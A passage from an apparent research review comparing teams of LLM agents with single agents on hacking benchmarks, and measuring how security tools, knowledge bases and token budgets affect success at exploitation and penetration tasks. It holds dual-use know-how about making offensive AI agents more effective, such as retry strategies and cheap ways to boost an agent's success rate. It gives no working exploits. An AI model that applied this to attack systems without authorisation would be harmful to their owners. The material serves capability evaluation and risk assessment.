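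In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tried a looser kind of team of different scaffolds running on the same model. Seven of the eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops the model (alias2-mini), two of the five scaffolds (CAI and GCAI, a small program derived from it) and the system that combines the scaffolds. They therefore have a commercial interest in the result. The researchers chose a mid-level model because a stronger one would solve the easier tasks in any scaffold and hide the differences between scaffolds.

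Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each solved 15 of 33 challenges from Cybench. Two other scaffolds solved ten each, and CAI solved seven. The individual results of Claude Code, Codex, CAI and one of the scaffolds that solved ten together covered 17 challenges. These four also solved 17 when they ran in parallel without communicating. When they could share findings through a common file, they solved 19, at a lower cost than without sharing.

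It is doubtful that sharing caused the increase. The paper lists five challenges that the scaffolds solved with the shared file but not without it. CAI solved three of them, but it never read or wrote to the file. Those three gains are more likely to be luck, because each configuration was run only once. The figures also conflict. Five gains and one reported loss would raise the total from 17 to 21, not 19, and an appendix lists 17 to 20 solutions for each of the four scaffolds.

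Even the result of 17 may have little to do with the variety of scaffolds. In an earlier test by the company, the same model solved 16 of the 33 challenges when it had three attempts at each. Running four scaffolds once each gives four attempts at each challenge, so most of their gain over a single run could come from the repeated attempts (see "How much of a team's advantage is extra computation"). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that frontier models may "smooth over scaffold differences", though they expect variety to matter more on harder tests.

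### Coding agents as a baseline

Researchers who build a team of agents usually also build the single agent they compare it with, and may put less work into the single agent. Coding agents are a tougher comparison because their developers have already put a lot of effort into memory and tool use, and because much of web hacking consists of writing a short program, running it and adjusting it.

Only four of the 13 frameworks in Peng and colleagues' test scored higher than both coding agents. Two of the frameworks ran on top of these same agents, so comparing each with its plain agent shows fairly directly how much the hacking-specific additions helped. XBow-Competition scored five points more than plain Kimi CLI, a difference equal to one success on a hard challenge, and Tinyctfer scored one point less than plain Claude Code. The plain agents were weaker on the hard tasks, each succeeding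 once in eight attempts, possibly because their general-purpose memory did not keep track of the findings that a long attack depends on.

In Bouchari and colleagues' test, Claude Code on Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 30 challenges, the same number as their own designs on GPT-5. But Claude Code had only one attempt at each challenge, while their designs had three. Its success rate per attempt was 63%, against 59% for the full design with a planner. Because the models differed, we can't tell which scaffold was better, but a general product wasn't far behind one designed for the task.

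In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three coding agents on the same model, GPT-5. Each agent attempted all 104 XBOW challenges twice, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass and 81 in at least one. OpenCode solved 57 in the first pass and 54 in the second, and Pi solved 58 and then 46. They also tried two prompts with security-specific instructions, but neither improved on Codex's default.

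Codex solved 70 challenges, or 67% of the set. The five specialised systems that Deng and colleagues ran on GPT-5 solved 40% to 49% of the same set with three attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different budgets and Dhakal and colleagues repaired some broken challenges. Still, it is hard for those differences alone to explain a gap of at least 18 points in favour of a plain coding agent with fewer attempts. The gap suggests that the older systems limited GPT-5's performance, and that much of the apparent value of a new scaffold could come from comparing it with them.

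Dhakal and colleagues concluded that specialised systems can still measurably improve on coding agents when both use the same model, and may be cheaper, although repeated runs of a plain agent matched or beat some of the specialised systems' published scores. The three coding agents also differed from one another by more than Deng and colleagues' five systems did on the same model. Codex cost about 2.3 times as much per pass as the other two.

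### Single agents that start their own teams

These coding agents are single agents only in the sense that nobody assigned them a team. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, reports that both main commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, can create sub-agents. It describes Claude Code as moving through set phases of work, limiting which tools each sub-agent may use, and letting agents start further agents. Codex used to let the model organise the work, but now has defined sub-agent roles and tracks how many levels deep the agents go.

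Whether a team forms depends partly on the model. XBow-Competition has a sub-agent intended for software engineering, but DeepSeek never called it in Peng and colleagues' main test, so they classed the framework as a single agent. When they used Opus 4.6 as the backbone model instead, the main agent delegated work on a few of the harder challenges. In one, it identified a cross-site scripting flaw and handed it to the sub-agent, which solved the challenge in a context window free of earlier attempts. XBow-Competition's score of 99 with Opus 4.6 therefore partly reflects the work of a team.

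In Bouchari and colleagues' test, Claude Code could also start other agents but rarely did. It did not run agents in parallel even for a challenge that required two simultaneous actions, apparently because the model failed to detect that it needed them. Peng and colleagues could not fully inspect commercial coding agents, so they counted each as a single agent unless the framework's developer had explicitly defined others.

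A comparison between "a team" and "a single agent" is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how many agents actually ran. It might be more useful to ask who divides the work. HPTSA's developers fixed the roles in advance, whereas with a coding agent the model decides during the attack. If models become good at delegating, a fixed team could lose its advantage even though dividing the work still helps.

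### Small gaps and the newest models

Many of these comparisons rest on differences of a few challenges, and a single system's results can vary by as much between runs. Codex solved 70 of the 104 challenges in each of Dhakal and colleagues' two passes, but only 59 were the same ones, so 22 outcomes changed even though nothing else had.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this effect on software repair by running seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. They calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of about 12 percentage points only half the time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported an increase from 15 to 19 solutions on only 33 tasks, which is also a difference of 12 points.

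Some differences between scaffolds exceed the noise. In Dhakal and colleagues' first pass, Codex's lead over OpenCode was statistically significant (p = 0.015). *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenCode on attacks against operating systems, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same limit on tool calls. Claude Code solved 31 of 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 20 (p = 0.035). Claude Code's lead came from the Linux tasks, since OpenCode solved six Windows tasks and Claude Code solved five. On ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made twice as many tool calls as Claude Code but never reached the final check in half of the tasks.

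The best scaffold can also change with the model. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable model they used, all three scaffolds solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell and does not manage its context.

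That result concerns software repair, and none of the hacking studies discussed here compared a team with a single agent on a model as recent as Opus 5.5. The closest evidence comes from Dhakal and colleagues, who also ran Codex on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Codex scored substantially higher with these models than with GPT-5, without any planner, assigned specialists or security-specific memory.

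## Experiments that add or remove security tools

Most of the comparisons above changed a system's tools along with its structure. Few studies have separated the two effects by keeping the structure fixed and changing only the tools. Of the papers reviewed in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 26% report an ablation and only 9% compare an agent with a plain model. The existing experiments suggest that tools help most when they let a model see or do something it otherwise couldn't. Adding other tools often makes little difference and sometimes hurts performance.

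### Naptime and feedback from a running program

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built Naptime, a single agent that looks for flaws in C and C++ programs. They tested it on part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In Meta's version, a model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input that would break the program. The model could not run the program or write out its reasoning. The best scores were 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and 0.24 on "advanced memory corruption".

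Naptime gave the model four tools:

- a code browser, for looking up functions and variables and finding where the program uses them
- a Python interpreter, for exact calculations and for building inputs
- a debugger, which pauses the running program at chosen points and shows the values it is working with
- a reporter, which submits a result to an automatic check

With up to 16 steps per attempt and 20 attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and 0.76 on the two kinds of test. But besides adding tools, Glazunov and Brand let the model reason in writing, allowed repeated attempts and added a crash detector, which catches memory errors that might not otherwise crash a program. They also found that many of the memory corruption programs had an unintended easy way to crash, so they ran a version without it. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo show the effects of some of these changes separately.

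| Test | Set-up | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | Original prompt with crash detector | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy crash removed | Original prompt with crash detector | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, easy crash removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

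Naptime greatly improved the score on buffer overflows, even with one attempt. On memory corruption, the crash detector alone doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, and Naptime's tools added only 0.04 more. The tools helped more when the model had 20 attempts. Going from one attempt to 20 raised the score by 0.40 with Naptime, compared with 0.10 with the original prompt. The benefit of the tools therefore depends on how much computation is used.

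Feedback from a running program helps because it lets a model correct a near miss. To get half marks on a buffer overflow test, for example, the model must produce an input whose length falls within a specific four-byte range. Without tools, it has to work out the length from the source code, with no feedback if it is a few bytes off. With a debugger, it can run the input, inspect the memory and adjust the length. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original prompt up to 20 times, every successful solution on these tests earned only half marks.

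A simplified calculation shows why attempts with feedback succeed more often than the same number of blind attempts. Suppose an input must meet five conditions and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.7^5, or 17%, and at least one of three blind attempts succeeds 42% of the time. If the model instead sees which conditions failed after each run and can keep the parts that worked, each condition gets up to three tries, and the probability of success rises to (1 − 0.3^3)^5, or 87%. Real feedback is rarely this complete, but even partial feedback spares the model from starting again.

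Not every model could make use of the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models had trouble chaining the necessary steps, from requesting the source code to reporting a result. The prompt also contributed to the low scores because it left out that the task required exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence with this information raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

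### EnIGMA and interactive tools

EnIGMA, also from 2024, addressed the narrower problem of using interactive programs such as debuggers. An ordinary shell tool returns output once a command finishes, but a debugger keeps the program paused and waits for the next instruction. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* explains that EnIGMA's interactive tools keep a session open between steps, so the agent can inspect a paused program and then decide what to look at next. The tools cover the debugger GDB and pwntools, a library that attackers use to exchange data with a program.

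Systems without this ability can get stuck even on simple commands. Peng and colleagues describe a run in which VulnBot tried to use a program that wasn't installed. The operating system displayed a prompt to install it, and the agent hung because it had no way to respond. Most of the frameworks they examined read a program's output but can't detect when the program is waiting for input.

A better debugging interface doesn't guarantee a better agent, though. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and two colleagues, 2026) compares EnIGMA with the general coding agent OpenCode and the default agent from Cybench. All three ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same debugger and other analysis programs installed. In each of ten tasks, the agent received the source code of an open-source project and had to produce an input that crashed it. OpenCode succeeded on all ten, at a total cost of $8.58. EnIGMA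 and Cybench's agent each succeeded on five, at total costs of $21.06 and $49.34 respectively.

Each agent ran only once per task, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap. If OpenCode and EnIGMA were equally good, all five differences would favour OpenCode only one time in 32. EnIGMA and Cybench's agent both simply cut off old history, and Lu and Chen suspect that this forced the agents to repeat analysis. The gap may therefore have little to do with debugging.

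### Failures that tools repair and failures they don't

Deng and colleagues studied more directly what tools can fix by reading the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of the five older systems they tested, and sorting the failures into two kinds.

In a capability gap, the agent has the right idea but can't carry it out. For example, it may recognise a SQL injection flaw but lack a suitable tool or get the syntax wrong. Capability gaps made up 42% of the failures. The other 58% were planning failures, in which the agent had already shown that it could use the tools it needed. Some agents forgot a password they had found earlier, some committed too early to one approach, and others kept gathering information without attacking.

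The balance between capability gaps and planning failures depended on the length of the task. On the short XBOW challenges, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, a simulated corporate Windows network with five machines, 79% were planning failures. A better scanner does little to prevent planning failures such as forgetting a password needed for the next machine.

In the ablation of PentestGPT v2, better tools, which Deng and colleagues call the tool layer, raised the system's score on the XBOW challenges from 54% to 68%, but the number of machines it compromised on GOAD stayed at two. Planning raised that number to three and memory to four.

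However, the two kinds of failure probably overlap, because many agents that failed to carry out an attack probably had other problems as well. If 68% of failures on the XBOW challenges were capability gaps and the tool layer had fixed them all, the score would have risen by about 31 points, but it rose by only 14. This comparison is rough, because the 68% comes from other systems running on other models. In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked. Its score rose from 27% to 38%, which means the documentation fixed only 15% of its failures.

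The tool layer offered 38 security programs through interfaces that check each request before running it and return the output in a fixed format. It also included ready-made sequences of attack steps and a searchable library of flaws and techniques, so the 14-point gain reflects knowledge and some planning as well as tools.

GOAD has only five machines, so a modest benefit from tools could easily go unnoticed, and the result there doesn't show that tools are useless on networks either. Cochise, which has attack routines designed for corporate Windows networks, compromised two of the machines with GPT-5, while the other four systems compromised one each. Tools that suit the target may therefore help even on long tasks. Incalmo's task programs are another example (see "Research tests on whole networks").

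### When a model can write its own tools

A model with a Python interpreter can often write a program to replace a missing tool. Peng and colleagues tested this by running CyberStrike, one of the single agents in their comparison, with 30 tools and with 115. It scored 55 out of 130 points with the smaller set and 58 with the larger one. With the larger set, it scored slightly higher on easy challenges (32 points against 28), lower on medium ones (21 against 27), and succeeded once on a hard challenge, which it never did with the smaller set. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference in total score mainly to chance.

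With 115 tools, CyberStrike made about 20% of its calls to specialised security tools on easy challenges and 41% on hard ones. With 30 tools, that share stayed below 8% on easy and medium challenges, while the share going to Python rose from 11% to 29% as the agent wrote code to do what the missing tools would have done.

Peng and colleagues conclude that self-written code can't replace specialised tools on hard challenges. The evidence is weak because the difference was only one success against none in eight attempts. The plain coding agents in the same study had Kali Linux's security programs and did no better on these challenges than CyberStrike with 115 tools, so a lack of tools was probably not the main obstacle.

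A stronger model may need specialised tools even less. *LEGION* (2026) reports a similar ablation with GPT-5.5, though on the defensive task of investigating attacks through a company's records. The researchers first removed the tools that detected suspicious activity automatically, then left the model with only database queries and a source of information about known threats. The results changed little, though the model found a slightly smaller share of the evidence.

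A tool adds capability if the model couldn't do the task without it; otherwise it only saves effort. Bouchari and colleagues' agents had no browser and failed every cross-site scripting challenge, so a browser might have added a capability. In CVE-Bench, the team's SQL injection agents could attack a database by hand, and sqlmap mainly saved them work. But when steps are limited, saving work can determine whether an agent succeeds. If removing a tool lowers the score, the drop may therefore reflect the step limit as much as the model's ability.

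In the runs Lu and Chen studied, agents spent 43% of their tokens finding and understanding code, often rereading the same parts. Lu and Chen built a tool that records how input travels through a program and what would make a particular operation unsafe. On 20 tasks, it reduced costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without lowering their success rates.

### Tools and knowledge that distract

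Extra tools can also hinder agents. With 115 tools, CyberStrike failed a cross-site scripting challenge that it had solved with the smaller set. It spent most of its steps on basic tools and never called a tool designed for cross-site scripting. Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. In SickHackShark, one of the teams that Peng and colleagues tested, the descriptions took up about 7,000 tokens and could be repeated in every call to the model.

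A tool can also hide feedback that a model needs. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, makes the model test attacks through Python scripts instead of sending requests directly from the terminal. On one challenge, the website's replies indicated which characters it rejected. Plain Claude Code received those replies and could adjust its next attempt, but Tinyctfer recorded only that the attempt had been blocked.

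Lu and Chen's main experiment shows how much an added tool's effect can depend on the agent. They used the same ten tasks to test four existing additions intended to make agents cheaper. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the other agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Addition | Codex | OpenCode | Cybench's agent | EnIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Compressed history | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Ranked guesses about likely flaws | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
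| Feedback on which code an input reached | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Searchable map of the code | 7 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

None of the additions improved every agent. Feedback on which code an input had reached seemed to help Codex and hurt EnIGMA, although differences of two tasks in single runs could be chance. The map of the code lowered the total from 28 successes to 23, and made EnIGMA nearly three times as expensive. OpenCode solved every task regardless, but each addition raised its cost. (Systems that combine models with fuzzers are covered in "DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge".)

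Libraries of security knowledge had similarly mixed effects. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from six frameworks and ran them again.

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |

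Cruiser's improvement had the clearest explanation. Its knowledge base contained sample passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it often failed to get past a login page. Without the samples, it found the right password by experimenting. HPTSA's documents had misled o3 in much the same way.

The other changes are harder to interpret. LuaN1ao consulted its knowledge base in only half of its 44 runs, and in those runs the searches made up at most 1.8% of its tool calls. Such light use probably didn't cause its seven-point drop. The average change across the five frameworks other than Cruiser is less than one point, so the knowledge bases had almost no overall effect.

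Stored test scripts helped with known flaws. CTFSOLVER automatically runs the scripts in its library against every page it finds, without waiting for the model to search for them. This helped it solve a challenge based on a flaw in the CVE catalogue, which it failed in both attempts without the library. A tested script for the specific flaw is evidently more useful than general advice about a type of attack.

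### Tool-protocol servers and the command line

Developers also have to choose how a model reaches its tools. The argument for a tool-protocol server is that security programs are easy to misuse from a command line. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for using these programs correctly, notes that a misspelled option or misplaced argument can make a command fail. A server can describe each option to the model and reject a malformed request before anything runs. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent that uses a debugger, a decompiler (which turns a finished program back into readable code) and other tools through such a server.

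The main argument against adding security tools is that the scaffold must resend their descriptions to the model with every request, which raises the cost. Training data also includes many examples of command-line use, so models may not need descriptions of common programs.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool-protocol server with a command line on one software task, changing a file in an online code repository, using seven scaffolds and five models. In 13 paired comparisons, the cost with the server ranged from 0.43 to 29 times the cost with the command line. Failures were equally common, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending with the server and 2.2% without it. The choice of scaffold had a more consistent effect. Two minimal scaffolds with no support for the protocol completed every run and were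 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when all seven used the command line.

The interface can also affect success. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested models with exactly the same actions, offered either as protocol tools or as commands. On simulated household tasks, the small open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with protocol tools and 56.7 with commands. On a shopping task, protocol tools did better, scoring 64.4 against 59.5 for commands. Neither interface was better for every model and task.

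The closest test in security is in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which studied how well agents can work out what a compiled program does. The agents either looked up parts of the program through a tool-protocol server or received all of its code at once. Receiving all the code mainly helped open-weight models. On one of the two challenges, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro did worse with the full output of one decompiler than with the server. The experiment changed both the interface and how much code the models saw, and none of these studies compared interfaces while giving an attacking agent the same security tools.

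Alier Forment and colleagues also found two problems that could distort any experiment with tools. Agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so researchers need to record which tools a model actually calls. In one set-up, a configuration error made the server refuse every request, but the run looked like an ordinary partial failure and only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. Before the team corrected the error, more than 40% of protocol spending appeared to have gone to failed runs.

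## How much of a team's advantage is extra computation

In the CVE-Bench experiments, the team read 4.4 times as many tokens per zero-day task as the single agent Cy-Agent, so it might have won even if dividing the labour were useless. The same doubt applies to HPTSA, because the single agent it was compared with would have reached about as many targets in five attempts as the team did in one. To isolate the effect of a team's structure, researchers have to give both systems the same budget, and the winner can depend on whether they measure that budget in tokens, money or time. Most evidence on budgets in hacking comes from single agents, and the most careful equal-budget comparisons of teams come from other fields.

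### Tokens, money and time

Token counts are hard to compare because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose a single agent takes 60 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history. It reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 1.83 million tokens. Three agents that start with empty histories and take 20 steps each read 630,000 tokens in total, ignoring any messages they exchange.

However, rereading recent text (cached input) takes less computation than reading new text. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of general agents, counts cached input at a tenth of the rate for new input, and output at twice the rate for new input. If the cached text in the example counts at a tenth and the rest at the full rate, the single agent's total becomes 237,000 and the team's becomes 117,000, so the team uses about half as much as the single agent instead of a third.

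The better system can depend on whether the budget is set in money or time. In Bouchari and colleagues' test on GPT-5, the full design with a planner was cheaper than the single agent and succeeded more often per run, so it clearly wins on an equal budget in dollars. But each of its runs took nearly three times as long. In roughly that time, the single agent could make three attempts, which solved 63% of the challenges, about one challenge more than the 59% solved by one run of the full design.

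Many hacking studies limit the number of attempts or steps, which doesn't directly control any of these quantities. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) instead gave each agent about $3 per challenge, adjusted slightly for the price of the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success on Cybench against a range of cost limits, counting a challenge as solved only if the agent solved it within the limit. A curve like this would show whether a team leads at every budget or only at large ones.

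### What one agent gains from more tokens

Models solved 8% of hacking tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Irregular also found gains from larger budgets in a parallel test with up to 1,000 turns per attempt. If the logarithmic trend holds, a team that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent should gain about twice what one doubling adds, whatever its structure.

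The extra tokens cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. AISI could not fully separate the effects of the scaffold and the model, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. This suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by AISI researchers, combined data on hacking with tests in other fields. It covered seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks. Each model ran as a single agent in a plain loop, with five attempts per task in each condition.

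| Benchmark | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain over usual budget (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 capture-the-flag challenges | 50 million | not calculated | all 10 |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | 100 million | not calculated | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
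| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two of 6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

"Still improving" is a low bar here. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the growth rate at the end of each curve from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget. They treated a curve as still rising if g was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this requires a gain of only 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. In 355 runs (71 challenges with five attempts each), two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would be enough. The result shows that 50 million tokens didn't quite exhaust any of the ten models, but not that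 much more was available.

On the hacking challenges, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer output tokens on those they could solve. These data came from earlier AISI tests, not from the paper's controlled experiment. Every model also ran in the same simple scaffold, so the results don't show whether a team would have made better use of the same number of tokens.

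### Human time and tokens

Longer tasks need more tokens. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 78 hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. They compared this with the time the task would take a skilled person and fitted a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

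A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week of work at billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted law, unless "thousands" means several hundred thousand. The fit also includes only tasks that some agent solved, and leaving out tasks that need more tokens than the budget allowed could make the slope look flatter than it is.

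*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles. It has a similar limitation because it included only problems the model solved at least half the time.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human about two hours if they can use 2.5 million tokens, and one that takes about 14 hours if they can use 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

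Giving every agent the same step limit could distort comparisons between teams and single agents. A team of five would have up to five times the total budget, and the single agent would run out first on long tasks. Dividing the labour should also help most on those tasks, so a team's lead on them could come from either cause.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A single agent can use a large token budget for one long attempt or several independent ones. Suppose the budget is 50 million tokens and a task needs at least 30 million. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens will all fail, while one long attempt might succeed. If the task needs only 2 million tokens but the agent chooses a workable approach 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. One long attempt does as well only if the agent notices its mistake and starts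 again, which GPT-4 often failed to do in the one-day experiments.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget, but only on the five benchmarks outside hacking. Splitting the largest budget into ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers questions without tools. On TerminalBench, which is closer to hacking because the agent works in a live computer system, the share rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting began to help only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long attempt.

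Independent attempts can also run at the same time. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four scaffolds in parallel and stopped each challenge at the first correct flag, the total time fell from 91.5 hours to 24. Running four at once would explain nearly all of that reduction. Stopping early saved little time because the 16 unsolved challenges took about 22 of the 24 hours.

More attempts help less when they fail for the same reasons. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on the defensive task of finding flaws in proposed code changes. The best agents each found about three quarters of the flaws. If their misses were independent, three of them together would find 98%, but the top three together found about 90%. Adding the four weakest agents to the top four uncovered only one more flaw. Teams of different models or specialists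 will probably have the same limit, unless their members fail differently on the hardest targets.

### Agents that share findings

In a third arrangement, several agents work in parallel and share their findings. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tested ten agents that posted to a shared forum against the best of ten independent agents. The team did better on eight of 12 technical tasks, none of them in hacking. On one task it averaged 79.0 points, against 69.1 for the best independent agent. Both groups had the same number of agents and the same running time, so the gain presumably came from sharing.

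On three tasks, teams with a manager that assigned the work scored below both the sharing teams and the independent agents at every budget. The other agents had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. HPTSA also routes its specialists' reports through a manager, but its performance fell sharply without the hierarchy. This may be because each specialist covered one kind of flaw, so the team needed a manager to choose between them.

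Agents that share notes can still duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents sharing notes on an automated research task that built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The notes recorded finished work but didn't reliably show what another agent was about to try.

These results suggest that independent attempts suit short puzzles that the tester can reset, and that one long attempt suits a long chain of dependent steps, as long as the scaffold keeps the history usable. Sharing findings should help most on a network or large website, where a password that one agent finds may be useful to the others. It should help less on a puzzle with a single flag, where failed attempts may reveal little.

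### Repeated attempts and a reliable check

Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. In hacking this is usually easy, because a recovered flag or an administrator login confirms that the attack worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how little computation an attacker would need to improve a single agent using this feedback. They ran the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Given one attempt at each puzzle, with up to 20 rounds of interaction, the agent solved 58%.

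The researchers then allowed eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, which cost less than $36, with no human expertise or stronger model. They tried five methods:

- making more attempts
- allowing more rounds in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, using the record of what went wrong
- training the model on its own successful runs on separate practice puzzles
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

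The best results improved on the original score by more than 40%, to a success rate of at least 81%. Part of this gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one. But rewriting the prompt also did better than the same number of plain repetitions, so the agent benefited from information about its failures. Rewriting the prompt takes only one extra call to the model per failure and doesn't require a team. Extra rounds helped less than they might have because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

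Training on 33 successful runs also helped, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. The model's results on these puzzles were easy to improve, so the 40% figure may not apply to stronger agents.

All this assumes that the attacker can restart from the same state. Wei and colleagues contrast a program copied to the attacker's own computer, which allows unlimited attempts, with a login page that locks an account after several failures. For targets like the login page, they count only the first attempt. An attacker could still train the model or redesign the workflow beforehand, but those methods used more computation.

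### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Several studies outside hacking have given teams and single agents equal budgets. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better.

They argue from theory that messages between agents can lose information. If one agent condenses evidence X into a message Y and another answers from Y alone, Y can't contain more information about the answer A than X did: I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X). This favours a single agent in principle, but a model may not be able to use everything in a long context, and then a good summary could still help.

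Which system did better also depended on the size of the budget. *PACE* (2026), which re-examined these results, reports that teams that debated their answers led single agents by 7.7 points with 100 reasoning tokens, a budget so small that it cut off the reasoning of both systems. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, single agents led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

Extra computation doesn't always help a team. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team that used two to three times as much computation as the single agent tied with it at 73.9%.

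Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested a single agent and four team designs with the same tools and prompts. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks. The table shows the single agent's score and the relative change for two of the team designs. In one, a planner directs sub-agents and checks their work. In the other, agents work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them.

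| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner and sub-agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The average change across all four team designs was −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. Crafting an object in Minecraft requires steps in a fixed order, and the planner created unnecessary subtasks that used up the budget.

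Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. The planner design fits this rule on the three benchmarks above the threshold but helped on only one of the three below it. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The rule is therefore tentative, though it is consistent with the small gaps between hacking teams and good single agents on newer models.

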